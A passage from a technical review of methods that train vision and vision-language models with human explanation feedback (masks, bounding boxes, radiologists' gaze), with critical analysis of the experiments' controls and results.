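The advantage was largest with CLEVR-XAI's exact masks, at 4.7 points on the shifted data. With maps drawn by people, it was 1.9 points on the shifted data and 0.8 on the rest. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this contrast does not show that people's maps are less accurate. But most of the impressive figures for this "human" supervision come from program-generated annotations.

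The comparison with random maps also shows only that bad maps do harm, not that good maps help. If the answer is "banana", a random map may hide the banana in every pass through the data, so the model can only memorise the answer. *VisFIS* reports in its appendix that giving random maps to only one of the four terms on CLEVR-XAI reduced accuracy on the shifted data from 43.8% to 36.7% for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty, but raised it slightly to 44.2% for invariance. The invariance term therefore worked just as well without information about which regions were unimportant. Random hiding is a fairer control for the method as a whole, because it regularises the model without repeatedly teaching it the same mistake.

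### When resemblance to a map predicts a correct answer

Across the models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the average resemblance between a model's sensitivities and the human map had a correlation of only 0.14 with its accuracy. Ying and colleagues then examined four million individual predictions and found that this relationship depends on whether the scores explaining a prediction are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what the model relied on. They checked faithfulness by applying the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests to the regions with the highest scores.

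When the model's scores were highly faithful, it was right about 90% of the time if the scores closely matched the human map and about 12.5% of the time if they did not match it at all. When the scores were unfaithful, their resemblance to the map was almost unrelated to accuracy. A method can therefore make a model's scores look more human without changing how the model arrives at its answers. The pattern does not prove that relying on the right regions causes correct answers, since an easy question could lead the model both to rely on those regions and to answer correctly.

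Measures of correct reliance also did not help to predict which models would perform well on shifted data. Accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding three such measures changed the correlation to 0.85.

### Tests that require looking

Later work has tried to measure grounding by a model's answers instead of its sensitivities. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) ask the model the same question with all objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. Both conditions are necessary because a model that ignores the image passes the first.

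Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, applied this measure to VQA-CP and found that about 72% of UpDn's correct answers were not grounded. Changing the usual answers had evidently left other ways to guess. They built a stricter test from GQA by altering the objects in the model's input while keeping the question. A cat becomes a dog in one version and a bird in another, and the correct answer changes with it. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to every version, so it can be right on at most one. UpDn's accuracy on the altered versions was 16%, and only about 4% of all its answers were correct without being grounded.

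Reich and Schultz also found a fault in how the maps reach the model. A person or program marks a place in the image, but UpDn receives only the object detector's description of that place, which may be wrong. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, the method trains the model to rely on that wrong description when it answers "cow". *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that only 30% of the GQA training questions came with correct descriptions of all relevant objects. Matching by location marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them had a description of a relevant object.

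They corrected the descriptions in the training data and matched regions by content as well as location. The table shows how much each method then added to UpDn's accuracy, compared with a model trained on the same descriptions without the method. It covers only shifted test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

| Method | Gain with the detector's descriptions | Gain with corrected descriptions |
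|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.1 points | +1.6 points |
| SCR | +0.2 points | +1.8 points |
| Aligning attention weights | −0.7 points | +3.6 points |
| VisFIS | +1.7 points | +6.3 points |

GQA's annotations were equally accurate in both columns, so a method can fail to improve a model because of the step that translates the feedback. The corrected descriptions also helped without any of these methods, raising UpDn's accuracy on the test with altered objects from 16% to 64%. Current vision-language models generally process the image itself instead of a list of detected objects, which avoids this problem. Ying and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to models that work from pixels.

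## Marking what an image classifier should ignore

In visual question answering, the relevant part of a photograph depends on the question, so people have to mark it again for each question. Some image classifiers pose a simpler problem because they rely on one spurious feature that a person can see and mark, such as a coloured patch stuck next to a mole. Marking the patch as irrelevant is relevance feedback in the form of a mask, and a person can do it without judging the mole.

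### Datasets with a planted clue

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez created this fault on purpose in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Their Decoy MNIST dataset consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25 × the digit, so the shade identifies the digit (every 3 has a square of shade 180). In the test images, the shade is random.

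A small neural network reached 96% accuracy on ordinary test digits. With the decoys, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing.

Other teams have added squares to pictures of clothes (Decoy Fashion-MNIST) and skin lesions (Decoy DERM). The program that adds the squares can also mark where they are, so it can act as a simulated expert whose masks are always exact.

### The loss, term by term

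Ross and colleagues train the network to minimise the sum of three terms:

right answers: −Σ yk log pk

right reasons: λ1 × Σ (Ad × gd)²

small weights: λ2 × Σ θi²

The "right answers" term is the usual training loss. pk is the probability the network gives to class k, and yk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The term is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability.

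In the "right reasons" term, Ad is 1 if the expert marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 if not. The gradient gd measures how fast the network's log probabilities, summed over all classes, change as pixel d gets brighter. The term is zero if tiny changes to the marked pixels have no effect on that sum.

The "small weights" term is weight decay, the usual penalty on the squares of the network's weights θ. The constants λ1 and λ2 set how much each of the two penalties counts.

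Suppose a network tells a 3 from a 7 using two pixels, one in the digit with a brightness of 0.2 and one in the square with a brightness of 1. It computes their weighted sum and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. The expert has marked the square, λ1 is 0.1, and λ2 is 0.0001.

| Weights (digit, square) | Probability of the correct class | Right answers | Right reasons | Small weights | Total loss |
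|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.256 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 6, 0 | 0.77 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.27 |

Without the expert's mask, the network would learn to rely on the square, which gives a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the digit. Once the mask is added, relying on the digit gives the lower loss, even though it leaves the network less certain.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant pixel is always zero. They also chose not to delete the marked pixels, because human masks may be imprecise. Under a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked pixel if that pixel is useful enough.

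Researchers normally choose the λ1 that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but here that data may contain the same false clue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are about equally large. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ1 reduced the network to guessing.

With exact masks, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose to that of a network trained on ordinary digits. However, Ross and colleagues reached the same accuracy without any masks. They trained one network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network to avoid those pixels. An expert would then only have to choose between the two networks.

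They also point out that a mask over the whole image makes all gradients small, and that this alone can improve a model. But on Decoy MNIST, they compared the correct masks only with no masks, not with misplaced or random ones.

### A loop of prediction, explanation and correction

These masks are made before training starts, so someone has to foresee the problem. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) instead let the expert react to what the network has learned, an approach they call explanatory interactive learning.

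In each round, the program picks an image, predicts its label and shows a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction. If the label is wrong, the expert corrects it and doesn't have to comment on the heatmap. If the label is right but the heatmap highlights something irrelevant, she marks that region. The program then retrains the network.

Training can use the expert's marks through the gradient penalty or through extra examples like CAIPI's, in which random values fill the marked region. In a test on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, a simulated expert found every false clue. Without corrections, the network had a test accuracy of 48%. One altered copy per image raised this to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty.

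Schramowski and colleagues also used a set of photographs in which only the horse images had a printed source tag, and the network had learned to rely on it. After feedback on the tag's location, the heatmaps no longer highlighted it, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. We should expect some loss when the test photographs contain the same tag.

### Sugar beet leaves on agar

The main study, which involved plant scientists, looked at Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. The team cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and took 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet a network trained on labels alone reached 99% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected leaves.

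The heatmaps showed that the network identified infected leaves by the agar, even when there were visible spots on the leaves. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background is always a wrong reason for a classification. The researchers applied her rule to every image as a mask covering everything but the leaf. They describe the interaction as simulated because she supplied one rule instead of correcting each image. The rule makes sense for a network meant to work outside the laboratory, where leaves do not lie on agar, but the agar was an excellent predictor for images from the same experiment.

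To test the retrained network, the team replaced the background in the test images with a uniform one.

| Test images | Labels only | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The masks helped in both altered tests. But a network that ignored the background completely would have stayed at 95%, so this one either still used the background or did worse because the images were artificial. The new heatmaps highlighted only the leaf, so they did not reveal this. The reason may be that the penalty acted on a late layer, where each position can already combine information from a wide area of the image.

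The method clearly failed on ordinary colour images, even though the physiologist's rule was just as correct as before. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ1 from 0.1 to 1,000, and none made the network ignore the background in every run. The retrained hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images lack, so the leaf alone may not have given the colour network enough information.

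### "Ignore this" or "look here"

The physiologist could rule out the agar, but even an expert cannot be sure where to look on an infected leaf without visible spots. Schramowski and colleagues therefore suggest that experts who are unsure of the right reasons concentrate on removing wrong ones.

Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of feedback on Decoy Fashion-MNIST: "ignore" masks covering the added square and "look here" masks covering the item of clothing. A program generated both, and both were exact. In one version of the data, the square appeared in a random corner, and in the other its position depended on the class.

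The Dice score measured how closely the network's heatmap matched the clothing. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the heatmap and the clothing each cover 100 pixels and share 65, the score is 0.65.

| Position of the square | Feedback | Match with the clothing | Match with the square | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.7% |
| | Look here | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.2% |
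| | Ignore | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.5% |
| Same within each class | None | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88.0% |
| | Look here | 0.44 | 0.03 | 84.5% |
| | Ignore | 0.70 | 0.04 | 86.2% |

Training the network to ignore the square shifted its heatmap toward the clothing more than training it to focus on the clothing did. Hagos and colleagues conclude that "ignore" feedback is more valuable and that the better heatmaps outweigh the small loss of accuracy.

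The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Both kinds of feedback made the classifier slightly worse, and without feedback its heatmap barely overlapped the square, so the masks had little to correct. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of feedback was only 0.3 points in one version and 1.7 in the other. The researchers give only one formula, which penalises attention inside the mask. That suits "ignore" feedback, but with a mask of the clothing it would discourage attention to the clothing, and the researchers do not explain how they adapted it.

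There are better reasons to expect people to find "ignore" feedback easier to get right. They only have to recognise one mistake, often with a heatmap that shows it. An incomplete answer also does less harm. If an expert overlooks one of two stickers, the network can still use it. But if she has to mark every relevant region and misses one, training pushes the network away from real evidence.

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) take the opposite view. They argue that stating the right reason is much easier than listing every way a model might go wrong, especially before anyone has trained a model. Indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks look almost identical except for the size of their beaks. A birdwatcher can say "look at the beak" but cannot list every accidental difference between two sets of photographs.

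Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, the network learns from the labels. In the second, it receives a copy of each image with everything outside the marked region blanked out, and an added layer learns to make the full image's features resemble those of the copy. In one test, networks learned to tell foxes from cats using 100 drawings, half of foxes with triangular heads and half of cats with round ones. The researchers then checked whether the networks could tell plain triangles from circles. Accuracy was 62% with labels only, 61% with Ross and colleagues' penalty and 81% with the new method.

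Ross and colleagues found that a network can learn from far fewer images when a mask covers everything it should ignore. They made 25-pixel coloured images that followed two rules at once, one about the four corners and one about the top row. With a mask over everything except the corners, a network needed fewer than 100 images to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But to supply that mask, an expert has to be right that 21 pixels are irrelevant, compared with only four for a mask over the corners.

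"Ignore" feedback therefore suits cases where the classifier has one visible fault and the expert cannot fully describe the evidence. If the dataset is small and the expert can point to all the evidence, as with the beaks, "look here" feedback is suitable.

### Boxes instead of outlines

Drawing a rectangle around an object is much faster than outlining it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested how well these bounding boxes work on two standard collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, for which people had drawn the boxes.

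A box around a horse also contains some grass, so the result depends on what the training demands inside the box. An older loss, called L1, pushes the network to spread its attention evenly over the whole box, grass included. Rao and colleagues proposed the Energy loss, which only increases the share of positive attribution that falls inside:

share = positive attribution inside the box / all positive attribution

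If 7 of 10 units fall inside the box, the share is 0.7, whether those 7 units are spread over it or concentrated on the horse's head.

The researchers then enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. With the Energy loss, the networks' attributions stayed focused on the objects almost as well as before, while with L1 they became steadily less focused. Boxes for just 25 photographs, 1% of the VOC training set, were enough to raise the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, and the F1 score for classification fell by only 0.3 points.

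These figures describe which parts of a picture the network relies on. To test whether its predictions also improve, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every training picture shows either a land bird on land or a water bird on water. In the test set, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. Again, only 1% of the training pictures had boxes. The researchers trained networks to identify either the kind of bird, treating the area inside the box as relevant, or the background, treating the area outside it as relevant.

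| Training | Naming the bird: worst group | Naming the bird: overall | Naming the background: worst group | Naming the background: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |

The worst group is water birds on land. The same boxes helped with both tasks when the researchers reversed their meaning, which suggests that the networks used the content of the feedback. Training the bird classifier with the reversed boxes would have been a stronger test.

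Boxes can therefore replace outlines when the loss does not require the network to attend to every part of the box. Rao and colleagues did not train comparable networks on exact outlines, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using the simpler boxes.

### How a correct mask can fail

The gradient penalty measures how the output responds to tiny changes around each training image, but not to larger ones, and no expert can fix this limitation, however accurate their annotations are.

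In Decoy MNIST, the square takes only ten shades in training, spaced 25 steps apart. A network's output could stay flat around each of these shades and rise steeply between them. Such a network could identify the digit perfectly from the square, yet its gradient would be zero at every training image. The penalty would then be zero too, even though every mask is correct.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, close this gap by penalising the largest gradient anywhere near the training image:

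robust penalty = λ × the maximum of ‖m × gradient at (x + m × ξ)‖ over all changes ξ smaller than ε

Here x is the image and m is the mask, which is 1 for irrelevant pixels. Only these marked pixels change. If ε allows the shade to move by more than 12.5 steps, the search reaches the steep part of the staircase and the penalty becomes large. If the gradient on the marked pixels is at most 0.1 everywhere in the neighbourhood, moving them a distance of 2 can change the output by at most 0.2.

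Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first tries random changes and keeps the worst. The second follows the gradient towards a bad change, as in an adversarial attack, which searches for small alterations that mislead a network. Both can miss the true maximum. The third computes an interval guaranteed to contain every possible gradient and penalises its far end, so it never underestimates the maximum but usually overestimates it.

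### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The researchers tested these methods on the ISIC collection of skin photographs. About half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch in the picture and none of the cancers do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. It could then miss cancer in a patient who has a patch.

Ghitu and colleagues divided the photographs into cancers, harmless lesions with a patch and harmless lesions without one. Only the photographs with patches have masks. They took this set-up from earlier work and do not say who or what drew the masks. The table shows the average accuracy over the three groups and the accuracy in the worst group, with standard deviations across training runs.

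| Training | Average of groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.0% | 51.7% (±3.1) |
| Original gradient penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% (±4.1) |
| Best earlier method | 83.3% | 70.9% (±2.1) |
| Robust penalty, gradient search | 85.7% | 66.7% (±1.9) |
| Robust penalty, intervals | 85.4% | 71.5% (±9.2) |
| Robust penalty, random changes | 87.3% | 78.2% (±4.5) |

The original penalty helped the worst group but lowered the average by more than nine points. Ghitu and colleagues found that it made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. The best earlier method combines that penalty with a limit on how much the output can change when the marked pixels change.

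Only the version with random changes clearly beat the earlier method. The interval version was 0.6 points ahead, but its results varied widely between runs. The ranking changed on the sugar beet images, where random changes gave a worst-group accuracy of 66% and intervals gave 82%. Anyone choosing a version for new data would therefore need a test set without the spurious feature, or at least one in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

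### Missing and damaged masks

Ghitu and colleagues next removed masks from the decoy datasets. On Decoy MNIST, models trained with the original penalty quickly lost accuracy as masks became scarcer, while those trained with the interval version were unaffected until no masks were left.

Part of this contrast may be an artefact. The researchers reduced weight decay in step with the share of images that had masks, so the original penalty had less weight decay as well as fewer masks. When they left weight decay unchanged, the worst-group accuracy of the methods that used it hardly depended on the number of masks. They suspect that weight decay, not the masks, produced much of the success that earlier studies reported. Weight decay makes a network smoother, and a smoother network cannot easily form a steep staircase, whether or not the square is marked. On Decoy DERM, which has larger squares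 and harder images, fewer masks slightly reduced accuracy for most methods.

The team also damaged the masks in four ways and measured the worst-group accuracy of the robust methods.

| Damage | What the mask then covers | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Part of the square | Minimal |
| Slight shift | Part of the square and some of the picture | Harmful, especially on Decoy DERM |
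| Move to a distant place | None of the square, some of the picture | Harmful, especially on Decoy DERM |
| Enlargement | The whole square and some of the picture around it | Most harmful |

Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to care more about the quality of masks than their number. The results support the more specific advice to avoid marking real evidence as irrelevant, because that is the harmful mistake. Shrinking a mask also makes it less accurate, but did almost no damage.

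This also explains why enlarging the boxes did no harm in Rao and colleagues' experiment. Their boxes marked what was relevant, so a larger box meant less background was treated as something to ignore, just as if an "ignore" mask had been shrunk. An annotator should therefore draw generously around an object the model should attend to and tightly around a patch it should ignore. The study of rationales for MultiRC questions fits this advice, since missing words did far more harm than extra ones.

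A person who wants to be sure of covering a patch may well draw too large a mask. Nobody measured this, because a program produced all the errors in the masks.

### Noisy guides and human ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested damaged feedback about where a model should look in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. Their method trains a network on deliberately disturbed images and also pulls its heatmap towards a guide map. To avoid the cost of annotation, the default guide is the photograph in greyscale, so brighter pixels count as more relevant. They argue that greyscale brings out the edges of objects, but under this rule a white wall counts as more relevant than the black dog in front of it.

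They added random noise to the guides or replaced them with maps labelled by people. The networks learned five kinds of object from one collection of photographs, Caltech101, and the table shows their accuracy on three others. (The paper's caption names VOC2007 as the training set, but the figures match those for Caltech101.)

| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 28.1% | 34.7% | 48.0% |
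| Greyscale guide | 38.2% | 39.0% | 46.6% |
| Greyscale guide, mild noise | 38.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| Greyscale guide, heavy noise | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| Human-labelled guide | 40.2% | 45.4% | 56.8% |

Human guides outperformed greyscale by 2 to 10 points, and on VOC2007 they turned a small loss into a clear gain. Among the experiments that damaged or replaced the feedback given to image classifiers, this one gives the most direct evidence that people's masks add something a simple automatic map does not. On Caltech101 itself, human guides added only 0.1 points, which would be expected if their benefit is in resisting distribution shift.

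The noise test is less informative about human error, because people's mistakes may not be random like speckle. Chen and colleagues did not test human maps assigned to the wrong photographs, which would have kept their typical shapes but no longer corresponded to the images.

### Bad masks and failed methods

When a trained network still relies on a spurious feature, the cause may be either the mask or the training method. Changing only the marked region can help distinguish the two. If a skin classifier's prediction changes when someone recolours the marked patch, the method has failed to enforce a correct mask. If the prediction stays the same but accuracy on new patients is still poor, the mask may have missed another spurious feature or covered part of the lesion.

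By this standard, the methods caused most of the failures whose causes are known. With the same exact masks on Decoy MNIST, the original penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 85% and the interval version reached 95%, so the difference came from the method. The physiologist's rule was also correct for the colour images of sugar beet, but the network kept using the agar.

Much less is known about experts' errors, because experts drew few of the masks. Programs generated the masks for the decoy datasets. Ghitu and colleagues say that automatic feature extraction produced the masks for the sugar beet images, so people only decided to exclude the background. People drew the boxes for VOC and COCO and labelled Chen and colleagues' best guides, but finding a horse or a dog takes no special training. None of these studies measured whether two experts would mark the same regions.

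The most likely expert error may be failing to notice a second spurious feature, which damaged masks don't simulate. Ghitu and colleagues cite evidence that when several spurious features are present, a model that stops using one may rely more on the others. For example, a dermatologist could mark every coloured patch perfectly, and the classifier could still rely on the lighting.

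## Radiologists' gaze and outlines as training data for chest X-ray models

Radiologists have supplied attributions for chest X-rays by outlining abnormal areas by hand and by reading X-rays in front of eye trackers, cameras that record where a person looks. Recording gaze takes no extra work from the radiologist, but researchers have to interpret it.

### What an eye tracker records

The eyes alternate between fixations, which are pauses on one spot, and saccades, which are quick jumps to another. Researchers usually keep the fixations and turn them into a map of the image.

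A fixation shows that a radiologist looked at a spot but not why. Suppose an X-ray shows fluid at the base of the left lung. The radiologist looks there because of the fluid, at the base of the right lung to compare the two, and at the heart because she checks it on every X-ray. If asked what shows that the patient has fluid, she would mention only the left lung. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of comparison in recordings of radiologists, who also learn checklists that take them through the whole chest. Gaze also doesn't show whether a spot counts for or against a diagnosis, since people look at both kinds of evidence.

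A radiologist can also look straight at a tumour and fail to recognise it. Kundel and colleagues found such errors in eye-tracking data as early as 1978, according to *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026).

Gaze changes with the task even when the image stays the same. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight residents and medical students read the same 35 chest X-rays three times. The readers made an average of 205 saccades per X-ray when they wrote free-text reports, 123 when they filled in a blank form, and 97 when given a form that an AI system had already filled in. They were about as accurate with the blank form as with free text. The important regions of the X-rays were the same each time, so a gaze map partly reflects the report format.

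### How closely radiologists agree

Kittisut and colleagues used recordings of five radiologists and three residents, who each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months. They compared pairs of gaze maps using the Jaccard index (also called intersection over union), which is the area the two maps share divided by the total area they cover. The FIX benchmark uses the same measure for surgeons' outlines. If two readers each look at 100 squares of a grid and share 58, they cover 142 squares together and the index is 58/142, or 0.41. The average for two of the experts when they read without AI assistance was also 0.41.

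A single reading covered 20.6% of the image on average. Two maps of that size would have an index of about 0.11 if placed at random in the image, and about 0.26 if placed at random within the same half of it. The experts therefore agreed more than chance would predict, but some of the agreement may only reflect that they all look at the chest rather than the corners of the image.

Experts also vary from one reading to the next. Combining each expert's unassisted readings of an X-ray expanded her map from 20.6% of the image to 33.0%, so she had looked at new places on later readings. The index between two experts' combined maps was 0.56. With AI assistance, a single reading covered only 10.3% of the image and the index fell to 0.23, partly because smaller maps overlap less by chance. The assisted readings also came last, when the experts had already seen each X-ray several times.

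Other measures give quite different impressions of how closely radiologists agree. Lee and colleagues analysed 41 X-rays that five radiologists had each read. The gaze paths of different radiologists had an average correlation of 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. But when the researchers replaced the recorded gaze with smooth blobs around its main clusters, the average similarity between two radiologists' maps exceeded 0.90. The radiologists had looked longest at the four central squares of a 4 × 4 grid, where the heart and lungs are, and any two smooth maps centred there will look alike. Comparing the radiologists' maps with one that marks the centre of every X-ray would show how much of the 0.90 comes from this, but Lee and colleagues report no such comparison.

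Radiologists draw outlines to show where a finding is, so an outline is more deliberate than a glance. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) asked two separate groups of radiologists to outline the same findings, of ten kinds. Both groups knew which findings were present. The average Jaccard index between the groups was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72. For two kinds of finding, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid, heatmaps from an ordinary classifier matched the first group's outlines better than the second group's outlines did.

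These figures understate how well the radiologists agree, because small differences in borders lower the index sharply. If two radiologists draw circles with the same centre but one circle has a 20% larger radius, the index is 1/1.2², or 0.69. Saporta and colleagues also asked the second group to mark the single most representative point of each finding. For four of the ten findings, including enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), this point fell inside the first group's outline more than 90% of the time. Radiologists can therefore agree on a finding's location while disagreeing about its borders. A training method that tolerates loose borders, as the Energy loss does with boxes, should suit such outlines better than one that treats every pixel's label as certain.

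Radiologists also disagree about how severe a disease is. In *Confidence-Aware Severity Assessment of Lung Disease from Chest X-Rays* (Zandehshahvar et al., 2024), one radiologist and two residents graded X-rays that five other radiologists had graded. Their agreement with the median of the five radiologists' grades was 0.78, 0.72 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

### Blacking out what a radiologist did not look at

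Kittisut and colleagues used the gaze recordings to train networks that grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). Their method, GazeRIB, turns each reading into a mask. A fixation keeps the pixels around it visible up to a radius r:

r = 50 + duration × pupil diameter / 10

A pixel at distance d from the fixation keeps this share of its brightness:

share = (0.7 + 0.3h) × (1 − d/r)

The duration is in milliseconds, the pupil diameter in millimetres and the radius in pixels, while h measures how reliably the tracker recorded the fixation. If a fixation lasts 250 ms with a pupil of 4 mm and h = 1, the radius is 150 pixels and a pixel 75 pixels away keeps half its brightness. Where fixations overlap, the program adds their shares of brightness and caps the sum at 1. It then blurs and rescales the mask and multiplies the X-ray by it, so regions far from any fixation turn black.

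The formula caps durations at 300 ms, so a two-second stare at a suspicious spot counts no more than a 300 ms glance, even though the long stare may be the best clue that the spot mattered.

The researchers first train the whole network on the blacked-out X-rays. They then replace its final layers, called the head, and train only the new head on the 80 original X-rays. The finished network takes ordinary X-rays as input, without gaze data.

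The researchers pooled several readers by putting all of the readers' blacked-out X-rays into one training set. They did not merge the masks, so each training image still shows only what one person looked at on one occasion. But the share of an average X-ray that is visible in at least one copy rises from 20.6% with one unassisted reading to 34.0% with readings from three people and 45.1% with readings from eight. This wider coverage may be why pooling helps. Training on highlighted text also worked better when the highlights included every word that any annotator had marked.

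The researchers tested seven network architectures with ten random seeds each. They used 2,897 X-rays of other patients, a fifth to decide when to stop training and the rest for testing. The main measure, macro F1, averages the F1 scores for the four grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. The table also gives the AUC for two outside collections, where the task was to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a random abnormal X-ray a higher score than a random normal one. All changes are in percentage points from a baseline that used no gaze.

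| Whose gaze | Blacked-out X-rays | Macro F1 | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | about 711 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.9 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.4 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Four radiologists and one resident | 3,541 | +5.3 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| All eight | 5,685 | +7.5 | +4.2 | +0.8 |

On the researchers' own test X-rays, the gains in macro F1 were statistically significant for all four panels but not for single readers. The panels also improved the AUC on the first outside collection. On MIMIC-Eye, only the eight-reader panel scored above the baseline, and its gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). The loss with single readers there was significant (p = 0.008) before any correction for the number of tests.

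The results differ sharply between two types of architecture, which the averages don't show. The first five architectures in the next table are convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels. The last two are transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

| Architecture | Macro F1, no gaze | One reader | Eight readers |
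|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 35.2% | 37.8% | 45.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 26.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.1% | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 32.5% | 33.8% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.4% | 34.2% | 42.1% |
| Swin transformer | 38.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Vision transformer | 24.5% | 17.4% | 17.1% |

With one reader, all five convolutional networks improved, by an average of 4.9 points, but the two transformers lowered the overall average to 1.9. The conclusion that one reader is not enough therefore depends partly on the choice of architectures.

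The vision transformer lost about seven points whether it learned from one reader or eight. It scored 17%, little better than the roughly 13% a program would score by answering "severe" every time. With eight readers, the Swin transformer's scores had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, so some runs must have scored far below its average. Kittisut and colleagues suggest that 80 source X-rays are too few for such networks.

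### The best reader at home

Training on one radiologist's gaze raised macro F1 on the internal test set by 3.8 points, more than training on any other radiologist's. The same radiologist's gaze ranked last of the eight on both external datasets, where it lowered AUC by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Across all eight radiologists, the internal gain correlated at −0.31 with the change on one external dataset and at −0.02 with the change on the other.

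Her gaze may have taught the networks something specific to one hospital's X-rays. But the eight readers' gains on that hospital's X-rays ranged only from 1.1 to 3.8 points, and the researchers did not test whether any two readers differed. She may therefore have ranked first mostly by luck, which would not carry over to new data. Either way, a hospital that chose its "best" reader from such results would have no reason to expect her gaze to help most elsewhere. With only eight readers, the correlations are also too uncertain to show that a reader's gain on one hospital's X-rays doesn't help predict her gain on another's.

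### What changed along with the gaze

The comparison with the baseline does not isolate the effect of gaze. For the baseline, Kittisut and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs and trained only its head on the 80 X-rays. For every gaze model, they first retrained the whole network on X-rays, which alone could have improved its predictions, wherever the black areas were. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. They kept most of the baseline frozen because retraining a whole network on 80 images risks overfitting.

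The models also received different amounts of training. With batches of 32 images, one pass through the data updates the baseline's weights three times, a one-reader model's about 22 times and the eight-reader model's 178 times. Because the stopping rule was based on passes rather than updates, the baseline may have stopped too early.

Comparing eight readers with one is fairer, because the whole network was retrained in both cases. Models trained on data from eight readers scored 5.6 points higher, but they also had eight times as many training images. Kittisut and colleagues argue that the number of images cannot fully explain the gain, because the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents but brought a slightly smaller gain. The same comparison suggests that the number of readers does not explain it either, since five readers did no better than three. However,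 each panel's gain has a confidence interval of about three points on either side, so the small differences between panels are inconclusive.

The researchers also did not compare real gaze with random or centred masks. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) points out that hiding random parts of an image is an established way to stop a network from depending on a single feature. The eight readers' masks turned 80 X-rays into 5,685 partly hidden ones, and this variety might have helped even if the masks had not been based on gaze. In visual question answering, random maps had raised accuracy as much as human ones.

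### What a matched control would look like

A matched control would change only the masks and keep the network, both training stages, and the numbers of images and updates the same. The choice of replacement masks would determine what the control tests.

| Images for the first stage | What it would mean if real gaze did better |
|---|---|
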